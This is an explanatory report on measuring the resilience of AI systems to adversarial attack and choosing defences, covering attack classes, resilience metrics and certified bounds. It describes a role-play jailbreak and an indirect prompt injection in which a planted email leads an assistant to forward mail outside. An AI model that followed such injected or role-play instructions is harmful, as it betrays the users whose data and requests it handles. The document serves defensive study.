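# Measuring the resilience of AI systems to attack as a basis for choosing defences

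## The attacks, the defences and the choice to be made

Most AI systems today learn their behaviour from data, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can tamper with the data, craft an input that the system misreads, or question the system until its answers reveal private information. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Measuring resilience means quantifying how well a system withstands attack, how soon its operators notice a failure, and how much damage the failure does before they fix it. An organisation can use these measurements to decide which defences to pay for.

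Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input as a spam filter does, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to stop the system working for other people, to make it give wrong outputs, or to get at private information. Generative systems add a fourth goal, to obtain help that the owner has tried to block.

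### Six attack classes

An attack class is a group of attacks that share a route and a goal. Six come up again and again.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Several US state agencies used face checks from the company ID.me when paying unemployment benefit, and ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks, and others used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

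Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Around 2016, several groups sent millions of emails to Gmail accounts to try to shift what Google's spam filter had learned, so that later malicious mail would get through. They could try this because the filter kept learning from new mail.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. In a familiar example, a user asks a chatbot to play a character with no rules, then asks the character the forbidden question.

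In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, to redirect what it does. The user is usually the victim. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one from a stranger contains an instruction to forward certain mail to an outside address. The assistant may comply, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because their term "prompt injection" also covers text that the user types.

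Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. If a firm sells credit scores by the query, a rival can submit many invented applicants and train a cheaper model on the scores it receives. Even an inexact copy can be useful, and an attacker can also use it to develop an evasion attack unobserved.

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The attack is possible because models tend to fit the records they were trained on more closely than other records.

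### Threat models

The danger of each of these classes of attack depends on the threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change. White-box attackers know everything about the system, while black-box attackers can do little more than send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

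White-box attackers are rare outside laboratories, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study them to find out how a system fares in the worst case. A buyer may mistake that worst case for the usual one. In one of their case studies, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that somebody had altered to deceive it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A buyer could not tell from a defence's good score against optimised attacks alone whether it would have stopped them.

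An attacker's resources matter as much as their knowledge. Recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would delay such an attacker by ten days at most, and by less if they could open more accounts for free. So a statement such as "this system resists 95% of attacks" has no definite meaning unless it specifies which attacks, who carries them out and with what resources.

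### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly while under attack. Resilience is broader. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines several NIST definitions into one. A resilient system reduces the size, impact or duration of a disruption because its operators have prepared for it, and because the system withstands or adapts to the shock and returns to full operation in time for the work that depends on it. This definition also covers accidents and natural events. For attacks alone, resilience means robustness plus the ability to detect a successful attack, limit its damage and recover.

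A more robust system can be less resilient. Suppose two spam filters each face 1,000 hostile messages a day from a new campaign. The first lets through 1% of them, but nobody notices for 30 days, so 300 messages reach their targets. The second lets through 3%, but an operator closes the gap after one day, when 30 have arrived. The first filter is more robust, but the second, with its operator, is ten times as resilient, at least if all messages do equal harm.

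Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, had very little robustness, and users poisoned it within 24 hours. Microsoft immediately took it offline, which limited the damage but was not a recovery, since the service was gone.

Writers do not consistently distinguish resilience from robustness. When Vassilev and colleagues say that training on stronger attacks makes a model more resilient, they mean more robust. Accuracy on test data, the usual measure of a model, covers neither property. As Eigner and colleagues point out, it does not account for attacks or for the way the world gradually changes from what the model learned.

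### Where defences act

Sorting defences by where they intervene is useful because this largely determines which attacks they can address and who bears the burden.

| Where it acts | Examples | Attack classes it mainly addresses | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Collecting from varied sources, checking files against published fingerprints, removing suspect records | Poisoning | Staff time, loss of useful records |
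| Model | Training on examples of attacks, safety training, adding noise during training | Evasion, jailbreaks, membership inference | Accuracy on ordinary inputs, computation |
| Input and output filters | Smoothing out fine detail in images, a second model that screens requests and answers | Evasion, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Delay, lost detail, refusal of legitimate requests |
| Permissions and human approval | No access to private files while handling untrusted mail, a person who confirms payments, query limits | Prompt injection, model extraction | Speed, convenience, staff time |
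| Monitoring and repair | Activity logs, suspension of accounts, tracing a fault back to bad records, retraining | Any attack that leaves traces | Staff time, interruptions to service |

Defences do not fit into categories as neatly as the table suggests. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (Brink, van Stijn and colleagues), a survey of defences for predictive models from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of several models that vote on each answer. The voting takes place while the system is running and is mainly intended to hinder model extraction, but it may also make evasion and poisoning harder, because an attacker has to deceive most of the models.

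A defence can also protect against one privacy attack but not another. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record, and so limits membership inference. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. Both attacks count as privacy attacks and both work by sending queries, so someone who buys "privacy protection" could easily assume that it covers both.

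Permissions and human approval differ from the other defences in that they limit the damage a compromised model can do. Vassilev and colleagues observe that current generative models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompting attacks, and describe designs that assume the model will produce malicious output once malicious people have access to it. If an email assistant cannot send anything without its owner's approval, a successful injection can do little more than produce an unwanted draft. Requiring approval makes the system considerably more resilient without making the model more robust, provided that the owner reads the drafts.

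Monitoring a model's ordinary accuracy reveals poisoning that degrades the whole model, but it can miss poisoning that affects only a few chosen inputs, or only inputs with a secret trigger, because these attacks can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

### The choice

The last column of the table lists what the defender gives up, and these losses mostly affect honest users every day, even if no one attacks the system. Training on attack examples usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Screening each prompt several times multiplies the computing bill. A filter set to catch more hostile requests generally also blocks more harmless ones.

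Consider an insurer with an email assistant, a model that flags doubtful claims and a chatbot for customers. Five proposals are on the table:

- a filter on incoming mail, which would hold back some genuine letters
- a human check on outgoing mail, which would slow every reply
- retraining of the claims model against evasion, which would misjudge a few more honest claims
- differential privacy for the same model, also at some cost in accuracy
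- a team to watch the logs

There is money for two. Conventional security, such as protecting the servers on which all this runs, draws on the same budget.

Organisations cannot choose defences from a list of attacks and defences alone. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how organisations should decide, and do not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use. They do suggest plotting each option by accuracy and robustness, and discarding any that another option beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining options form a Pareto front, and in most cases there is no mathematical way to choose among them. Brink and colleagues show which attacks each family of defences protects against according to the literature, but they did not test how well any of the defences work. A buyer cannot simply read the literature either, because they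 counted 24 papers on defence for 2014 and 5,415 for 2023. The search behind the later figure was broad enough to include much unrelated work, but many of the supposed breakthroughs turned out to be small changes to existing methods.

Without further help, the insurer would ask its security staff, who would go by experience, recent incidents and what similar firms have bought. Any numerical framework has to improve on their judgement.

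### Four tests of usefulness

A framework here means a set of measurements and a rule for using them to choose defences. Whether a framework is worth having depends on four things.

A measure of resilience should rank defences correctly for a given attack class. If two filters both claim to stop prompt injection, the one with the higher score should stop more of it under the buyer's threat model. But Vassilev and colleagues report that results in the field are routinely incomparable, because papers rely on different assumptions and methods. A ranking compiled from published attack success rates (the shares of attempts that succeed) may therefore reflect differences in test conditions more than differences between the defences.

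A measure of resilience should also allow comparison across classes of attack. The insurer had to decide whether to spend on defending mail or claims before choosing between two mail filters, and there is no obvious way to compare a percentage of blocked injections with a reduced chance that somebody identifies a patient in the training data. The comparison needs a common unit, which would most likely come from an estimate of harm, and that estimate may be much less reliable than the measurements that go into it.

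Over time, attackers read about defences and change their methods. An attack designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence is called an adaptive attack, and many defences have failed against such attacks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen published defences. A useful score has to hold up when attackers adapt, or at least come with an indication of how far it would fall.

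Finally, the framework should lead to choices that are both different from and better than those made without it. If it recommends what the security staff would have bought anyway, it has cost money and changed nothing, however accurate its figures. If it wrongly overrules them, it has done harm, and precise-looking numbers may make the mistake harder to challenge. Checking whether the framework improves choices requires making the same decision with and without the numbers, and having some way to tell afterwards which choice turned out better. Testing a defence does not provide this comparison.

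## Choosing a mathematical definition of resilience

Before the insurer can score its five proposals, it has to settle what a score means. A simple definition comes from the Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017). The institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides a model's usefulness under attack by its usefulness without one:

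robustness = U(f, M(X)) / U(f, X)

Here f is the model, X the data it receives, M the attacker's manipulation of those data, and U the owner's chosen measure of usefulness, such as accuracy. A claims model that is right about 90% of honest claims and 72% of altered ones scores 72/90 = 0.8. A model that labels every claim "honest" scores a perfect 1 because its answer never changes, so buyers should always look at the model's usefulness without an attack as well.

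The larger difficulty is that this score covers only one attack. Comparing k models against m attacks takes k × m experiments, and identifying the most robust model then requires combining each model's m scores into a single number. The Software Engineering Institute suggests an average, perhaps weighted by how important or how likely each attack is. Other researchers use the worst score, the minimum resources a successful attack needs, or the system's behaviour over time. In the formulas below, L(s, a) is the loss that system s suffers under attack a, as a share of its normal performance.

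### Worst-case loss

The most cautious definition looks only at the most damaging attack:

W(s) = max L(s, a), over every attack a in C

C is the set of attacks within the attacker's capability limit. For evasion, it might contain all changes to an image that are below a certain size. For poisoning, it might contain every way of rewriting up to ten training records.

Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, work out a poisoning case in full. (What they call "resilience" is robustness only.) They study linear classifiers, which separate two classes of record, say normal and irregular heartbeats, with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and all the data, has unlimited computing power, and can rewrite at most α₊ of the n₊ positive records and α₋ of the n₋ negative ones. The score of a learning algorithm P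 is

V(P) = max, over all D and D′, of the larger of e₊ and e₋

where D is any original training set of the given size, D′ is any version of it that the attacker could produce, and e₊ and e₋ are the shares of positive and negative records in D that a classifier trained on D′ gets wrong. V runs from 0 to 1, and high is bad. At 1, some attack makes the classifier wrong about an entire class. Park and colleagues weight the two kinds of error equally because they do not know which one the attacker would prefer.

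Support vector machines, a standard method that places the line as far as possible from both classes, do very badly on this measure. One altered record is enough to bring V to 1, because the attacker can move the record so far out that it drags the line with it. Park and colleagues propose a method that simply counts mistakes and accepts only a line that gets more than half of each class right. As long as the attacker rewrites fewer than half the records in each class, V for this method cannot exceed

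g = max{ min[2α₊ + α₋, α₊ + (n₊ − 1)/2] / n₊ , min[α₊ + 2α₋, α₋ + (n₋ − 1)/2] / n₋ }

If each class has 50 records and ten in each are altered, both minimums are 30, the smaller of 30 and 34.5, so g is 30/50, or 0.6. The designer can then count on at least 40% accuracy in each class of the original training data, which rules out total failure but is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Park and colleagues also tried the methods on 86 heartbeat records, 37 in one class and 49 in the other. Altering a single record raised V to 1.0 for the support vector machine, while V stayed at 0.027, or one error in 37, for the two mistake-counting methods. When the attacker altered 16 records in the smaller class and 21 in the larger, the mistake-counting method without the majority rule also failed completely. With the rule, V was 0.59, compared with the 0.92 given by the formula. A gap is expected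 because the formula covers every kind of attack and every data set, and the experiment used only one of each.

How vulnerable the support vector machine appears depends on C. If the attacker could not place records at extreme values, for instance because the owner clips values before training, this particular attack would be much less effective. Park and colleagues doubt that clipping would be enough, since owners often do not know the proper range and an attacker might tamper with the data after it is clipped.

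Comparing algorithms under this definition still involves an average. Park and colleagues compare the resilience of two algorithms by counting the combinations of α₊ and α₋ at which the bound reaches 1, which means total failure. With 50 records in each class there are 2,601 combinations. The support vector machine avoids total failure in only one of them, the one with no attack, and the majority method avoids it in 625. This count gives an attacker who can rewrite every record the same weight as one who can rewrite three.

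*Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) notes that a good worst-case guarantee spares users from having to work out which inputs matter in their own application. Such guarantees are scarce for large models, though. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), most of the non-random defences tested had close to 0% robustness against an adaptive white-box attack. The paper adds that this does not make them useless in practice. But a buyer can't use worst-case scores to choose between defences that all score about zero.

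Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require robustness to most changes to an input instead of all of them. On three collections of small images, they report a better balance between ordinary and worst-case performance than adversarial training (training on the most damaging examples that a search can find), with considerably less computation. Whether this is enough depends on how thoroughly an attacker searches. If 1% of possible changes fool a model and an attacker can try 500 at random, the chance that at least one works is over 99%.

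### Average loss over possible attackers

Instead of the worst attack, the owner can consider all of them in proportion to their probability:

E(s) = Σ p(a) L(s, a)

where p(a) is the probability that the next attack is a, and the probabilities add up to 1.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, develop this idea for evasion. They describe the attacker by a distribution p(x′ | x, θ), the probability that the attacker turns the true input x into x′ when the model has parameters θ. Because θ appears in it, the distribution can represent an attacker who knows the model. The probability that the model gives the correct label y is then an average over everything the attacker might send:

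p(y | x, θ) = ∫ p(y | x′, θ) p(x′ | x, θ) dx′

Arce and colleagues train models to make this average high across the training data, but it could equally serve as a score. In a second version, they leave training unchanged and work backwards from each suspicious input to the clean inputs it might have come from.

Two well-known defences turn out to be limiting cases. Suppose all the probability falls on the single most damaging change within the limit, and the designer keeps one best set of parameters with no prior preference among them. The result is ordinary adversarial training, so the worst case is itself an average, taken over an attacker who always finds the best move. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, comes out of the second version. There the imagined attacker adds random noise, equally in all directions and without looking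 at the model, and any clean input is as likely as any other beforehand. (Proofs about smoothing cover deliberate attacks too, as the next section explains.)

Averaging over attacks requires p, the probability of each attack, which is hard to estimate. Past incidents are evidence only about past attackers, and p changes once attackers learn which defences the system's owner has installed.

### The least effort for a given success

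A third approach fixes what counts as success and looks for the cheapest way to get there:

K(s) = min c(a), over all attacks a with L(s, a) ≥ τ

Here c(a) is the cost of attack a to the attacker, and τ is the loss at which an attack counts as a success. A high K is good.

For image classifiers, researchers usually take c to be the size of the change, which they may measure as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the L₂ norm) or as the largest change to any one pixel (the L∞ norm). An image's radius of robustness is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's answer. Each test image has its own radius, so researchers must also choose how to summarise the radii. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) shows that the two common summaries, the smallest radius and the mean, depend on the choice of test images. Removing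 one image can change the smallest radius, and the mean depends on how many images are easy or hard. A difference between two classifiers on either summary may therefore be quite weak evidence that one is better.

*RoBIC* (2021), a set of benchmarks for image classifiers, keeps more of the information by using a curve P(D), the share of test images on which an attack succeeds with a change no larger than D. RobustBench, another benchmark, reports only the point D = 0.5, which *RoBIC* criticises as arbitrary. The curve also shows how close this family is to the worst case, since it gives both the damage possible within a given attacker's budget and the budget needed for a given amount of damage. If the curves for two models cross, each model is better at some budgets.

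Any K that comes from an experiment is only the lowest cost anyone has found so far. A better attack could lower it at any time, so proved limits are worth having. Pixel distance is also a doubtful measure of cost. Vassilev and colleagues describe phishing pages whose makers cropped and masked images, which is a large change in pixels but takes a minute's work. Money, queries and hours of expert time are closer to what attackers spend, and a later section covers how to measure them.

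### Performance averaged over time

None of the definitions so far gives any credit for noticing an attack and repairing the damage. Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, argue that this is the heart of resilience, since owners should expect some attacks to succeed. They suggest

R = AUC / (F(0) × T)

where F(t) is the system's functionality at time t, F(0) is its level before the attack, T is the length of the mission, and AUC is the area under the curve of F from start to finish. R is simply average functionality as a share of the starting level.

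R depends on both the share of hostile messages a filter lets through and how long it does so. For the two spam filters in the previous section, if F is the share of hostile messages stopped and T is 30 days, the filter that let through 1% all month has an R of 0.99, and the one that let through 3% for a single day has an R of 0.999.

Kott and Linkov propose the formula only tentatively. They say researchers still have to work out how to quantify functionality and how to account for attacks and responses that vary over time. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) summarise the objection in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, saying that such a generic definition is not enough until someone ties functionality to the system's purpose.

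The choice of F can greatly change R. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) describes a simulation in which an attack on a military system halved its technical performance but made no significant difference to the mission. If the loss had lasted throughout the measurement period, R would have been 0.5 if F were technical performance and close to 1 if F were, say, flights flown. Ligo and colleagues also point out that functionality has several dimensions, because a system must keep data private as well as keep running. Membership inference against the insurer's claims model would not slow it down. The attacker could learn a customer's medical history, which no repair could undo, yet R would stay at 1 if F measured only speed.

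R also depends on the choice of T. A complete outage of four hours gives an R of 0.5 over an eight-hour shift and 0.994 over a 30-day month. R is 0.9 both for a system that stops entirely for three days in 30 and for one that runs 10% below normal all month, although an ambulance dispatcher would not regard the two as equal.

Cadet and colleagues deal with some of this by making the owner's priorities explicit:

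drop in resilience = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ × cost(i, j)

Here nⱼ is the number of time steps in an interval at which the attacker disrupts service j, cost(i, j) is the damage this does to goal i, and wᵢ is the weight of that goal. The goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and their weights add up to 1. Dividing by the largest possible drop makes results comparable between networks. A single interval covering the whole attack hides the recovery, and intervals of one step are too noisy to read, so the paper uses intervals of a tenth of the total length. It tests the formula on simulated computer networks. Each drop is for a particular attacker strategy, so covering several attackers requires aggregating again.

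Kott and Linkov offer four checks on any resilience formula. Repeated measurements should give about the same value, and so should measurements on similar missions. Stronger defences should normally raise the score, and stronger attacks should lower it. If the score doesn't change as expected, there may be a good reason, such as a new defence that introduces a new weakness, but someone should identify it.

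### A composite index

Some authors combine several properties instead of choosing one definition. *Quantifying AI Vulnerabilities* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2024) reasonably objects that most existing measures cover only one type of attack and assume an attacker who never adapts. It proposes an index with three parts, drawn from complexity theory, dynamical systems and game theory.

The System Complexity Index is SCI = K(A) / log(n), where K(A) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the AI system A (the length of the shortest program that could generate it) and n is the number of possible inputs. Kereopa-Yorke reasons that complex systems are harder to check and so more likely to hide weaknesses. He acknowledges that K(A) can't be computed in general and substitutes the compressed size of the system, which gives only an upper bound. Complexity is also only loosely related to whether attacks succeed. Adding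 a second model to screen requests makes a system more complex, so its SCI gets worse even if the screen stops every attack.

The Lyapunov Exponent for AI Stability (LEAIS) is maxᵢ (1/t) log‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖, where f is the system's output, xᵢ is one dimension of its input and t is a number of time steps. In physics, a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby starting points drift apart as a system runs. We can estimate the sensitivity term by nudging inputs and measuring how the output changes. But a classifier that answers once does not run through time steps, so it is unclear what t should be. The formula also evaluates sensitivity at a random input, but attackers choose their inputs.

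Nash Equilibrium Robustness is NER = minᵢ min ‖sᵢ − sᵢ′‖, where sᵢ is player i's strategy at an equilibrium and sᵢ′ is a different strategy. At an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Kereopa-Yorke intends NER to be the smallest deviation that breaks the equilibrium. But the formula doesn't require the deviation to break it, so if strategies can vary continuously, the smallest deviation is arbitrarily close to zero. The suggested estimate is the distance between each player's current strategy and that player's best response. These are the same once play settles into an equilibrium, so the estimate is then zero for both strong and weak systems.

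The overall score is w₁ × SCI + w₂ × LEAIS + w₃ × NER, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. High SCI and high LEAIS are bad, but high NER is good, so a higher score could mean a safer system or a more dangerous one. The measures also differ in scale. For a model that compresses to one megabyte and reads greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, SCI is about 1,300. With t = 1, LEAIS reaches 10 only if the output moves 22,000 times as far as the input. With equal weights, the overall score would measure little other than file size.

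Kereopa-Yorke does not calculate the index for any system, compares it with other methods only in words, and calls for empirical studies. As it stands, the index is not a usable basis for choosing defences. Cadet and colleagues' composite measure is better. It also adds up different quantities, but they are all in units of cost to the owner, so a higher value is always worse.

### How the ranking reverses

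Suppose an owner must choose between two systems and has measured exactly how much performance each loses under one weak and one strong attack. System A loses 5% under the weak attack and 60% under the strong one, while System B loses 20% and 30%.

| Definition | What the owner also has to decide | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | Attackers can mount only the weak attack | 5% | 20% | A |
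| Worst-case loss | Attackers can mount both | 60% | 30% | B |
| Average loss | Both attacks are equally likely | 32.5% | 25% | B |
| Average loss | Nine in ten attacks are weak | 10.5% | 21% | A |
| Least effort | Success means a 10% loss | Strong attack needed | Weak attack is enough | A |
| Least effort | Success means a 50% loss | Strong attack is enough | Neither attack succeeds | B |
| Average over time | One strong attack in 30 days; A takes one day to repair, B four | 98% | 96% | A |

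In every row, the second column is a judgement about attackers or about what the owner minds losing, and this judgement determines which option is better. For the average, if q is the share of attacks that are strong, A's expected loss is 5 + 55q per cent and B's is 20 + 10q per cent. These are equal when q is one third, so an owner who expects a smaller share of strong attacks should prefer A.

The Software Engineering Institute gives a general rule of this kind for deciding whether to harden a model. If q is the probability that an input has been manipulated, hardening is worthwhile when

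benefit > ((1 − q) / q) × cost

where the benefit is the performance gained on manipulated inputs and the cost is the performance lost on honest ones.

Reversals also occur in real data. Arce and colleagues tested several defences on images of handwritten digits. A model trained on a mixture of attacks classified about 97% of clean images correctly, and did better than a model that corrects inputs as they arrive on three of the four attacks. On the most damaging attack, it scored 70% and the correcting model scored 81%. A buyer who judges by the worst case would choose the correcting model. Averaged over the four attacks with equal weights, the two are almost equal, at 84.25% and 84%. The correcting model got only 89% of clean images right, so by the institute's rule it gains 11 points on images from the most damaging attack and loses 8 on clean ones. If every error does equal harm, it is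 the better choice only when more than about 42% of all images come from that attack. If an error on an attacked image did 100 times as much harm, the threshold would drop below 1%.

These results are narrow. The classification tests used one simple set of images, and the training mixture included some of the same types of attack as the test. For comparison, Arce and colleagues used a model adversarially trained only on one-step attacks, so its poor result (14% on the strongest attack) is weak evidence of how well adversarial training can work.

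The insurer probably needs more than one definition. Anyone can write to its email assistant, and a single message that gets customer files sent out could be a disaster, so the worst case an outsider could cause seems the right measure for that system. Its claims model faces thousands of customers with very different skills, and the firm can absorb some fraud, which suggests an average. The benefit of the team that watches the logs will show up only in a measure that tracks losses over time. The insurer should write these choices down before it sees any scores, because a supplier could make either system in the table above the winner by picking the definition. It should also keep the separate loss for each attack, so that it can recalculate the ranking when its view of the attackers changes.

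## Proving limits on what an attacker can do

Experiments can only estimate the worst loss an attack can cause or the least effort an attacker needs to succeed, because somebody may find a better attack. A certified bound is a proved limit on what any attack within a stated threat model can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) traces the interest in such proofs to an arms race in which every proposed defence seemed to fall to a strong enough attack.

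### A safe distance for evasion

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, is widely used to produce certificates against evasion. Although its noise is random, it works even against an attacker who chooses each change carefully.

Suppose the owner adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in an image. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original. An attacker who alters the image moves the centre of the cloud but cannot control the noise, so if the move is small, the new cloud still largely overlaps the old one. The votes can then change only a little, whatever the attacker knows about the model.

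How far does the attacker have to go? Say the classifier labels at least 90% of the copies "cat". The attacker would do best if the boundary between "cat" and everything else were a flat wall standing square across the path, because each step would then carry as many copies as possible over it. With 90% of a normal distribution on the near side, the wall is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The attacker must move the centre that far before the vote ties. In general, the safe distance, or certified radius, is

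R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound on the probability of the top label, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. No change to the input with a straight-line (L₂) length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The formula assumes that one rival label gets all of the remaining 10%. If the owner can show that no rival gets more than 2%, a fuller version of the formula raises R to 0.83.

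Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the owner estimates it by counting votes and subtracting a margin for chance. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per input. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, about 9,100 must agree before the owner can claim a lower bound of 0.9. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1, so the number of copies caps the radius the owner can prove. For σ = 0.5, going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies takes ten times the computation but raises the cap only from 1.60 to 1.91.

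The certificate holds only if the attacker's change is small in L₂ distance and the attacker cannot predict the noise. Even then, the owner must accept a small chance (0.1% in this example) that the vote count was misleading.

### What the best certificates cost

Researchers usually report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Recent results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, indicate what certified accuracy is achievable.

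Most classifiers do badly on noisy images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, put a separate network in front of the classifier to remove the noise, and train the classifier on the cleaned images it classifies worst. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to both remove the noise and classify the image.

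*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the network's scores cannot change by more than the input does. In the simplest case, with two labels and one score, if the score is 0.5 above the decision threshold, no change to the input shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer. This guarantee is certain, requires no noise and takes a single run of the model.

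| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 | Work per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, separate cleaning network | 79% | 74% | 64% | 10,000 noisy copies |
| Smoothing, one deep network | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 100,000 noisy copies, 1 min 41 s |
| Smoothing, one smaller network | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 10,000 noisy copies, 6 s |
| Distance-limited network, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | Not reported | 22.4% | One run |

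The table is weak evidence that the method in the top row is better than the one in the second. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, which leaves a margin of error of about nine points either way. Both smoothing papers also test an older method, diffusion-denoised smoothing. Without fine-tuning, it gets 54% at radius 1 in one paper and 41% in the other, which used a different underlying classifier and different test photographs. That difference is as large as the top row's lead over the second. Lei and colleagues also fine-tune a separate version for each noise level, so the figures within one of their rows may come from different versions.

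The loss of ordinary accuracy can be modest. A classifier that Lei and colleagues used for comparison got about 81% of clean photographs right by itself and 76% with diffusion-denoised smoothing. Larger radii reduce accuracy more because they need more noise. The ordinary accuracy of the model in the top row drops from 79% to 68% at the noise level needed for radii of 2 and above, and only 29% of its answers are both correct and certified at radius 3.

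Computing time varies widely between methods. The slowest method that Lei and colleagues tried took 52 minutes per photograph on one graphics processor and reached 64.6% at radius 0.5, two points more than their 6-second version. If the insurer wanted to certify 1,000 photographs of damaged cars a day, that processor would need 1 hour 40 minutes for each day's photographs with the fast version and 36 days with the slow one.

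Lin and colleagues replace most of the noisy runs with a calculation, and report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The calculation treats part of the network as if it responded linearly to noise. Their confidence margin covers random variation in sampling from this approximation, but not the error of the approximation itself. They offer a theoretical justification for the certificates, but a buyer should have somebody check it before treating the results as equivalent to ordinary smoothing.

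Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. For most buyers, though, certainty isn't yet worth the loss of accuracy. Their network for radius 1 misclassifies 59% of clean photographs. Another version, for the radius of 0.14 that is usual for this family of methods, is 57.0% accurate on clean photographs and has a certified accuracy of 41.2%. Scale is improving results: the earlier network they compare with at radius 1 had a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

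### A number of records for poisoning

Voting can also produce a proof against poisoning, provided that no two models share training data. The owner splits the records into, say, 100 separate parts, trains one model on each and answers every query by majority vote. An attacker who alters one record affects one part, and so changes at most one vote. In general, if the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the leader is safe as long as the number of altered records is less than

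(v₁ − v₂) / 2

Suppose 70 models label a claim "honest" and 30 label it "doubtful". Altering 19 records leaves the vote at 51 to 49 or better, and altering 20 can produce a tie. This holds even if the attacker rewrites those records completely and knows everything about the models. Park and colleagues' bound for linear classifiers limited the errors over a whole training set, whereas the vote gives a separate limit for each query. A claim that splits the models 52 to 48 has almost no protection.

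The count of 20 assumes that an altered record stays in its part. Some designs assign each record to a part by its hash, a number calculated from the record's content, so altering a record can move it to another part and change two votes. That halves the bound to about ten. The bound also requires that the models have nothing else in common that an attacker could reach. If all 100 start from the same pre-trained model, or one clerk labels every claim, an attacker who compromises either may be able to change every vote.

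The main drawback is lower accuracy. If the insurer has 50,000 past claims, each model learns from only 500. Splitting the data into 1,000 parts would raise the bound to 199 records if the vote stayed at 70% to 30%, but that split probably would not hold, because each model would learn from only 50 claims. Training takes about as much computation as before, since each record is still used by one model, but every answer now requires running all 100 models.

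Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed this defence for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). On a simple set of handwritten digits, they could guarantee at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, they could guarantee half against only nine inserted images. The insurer's 20 records would be 0.04% of its claims. That limit might be enough against a single dishonest customer, but it does not cover a fraud ring that files hundreds of claims a year.

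### A limit on guessing who was in the data

Differential privacy is a property of the whole training procedure, in which designers usually cap the influence of each record as well as adding noise. A procedure M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

In words, one person's record can make no result much more likely than it would have been without that record.

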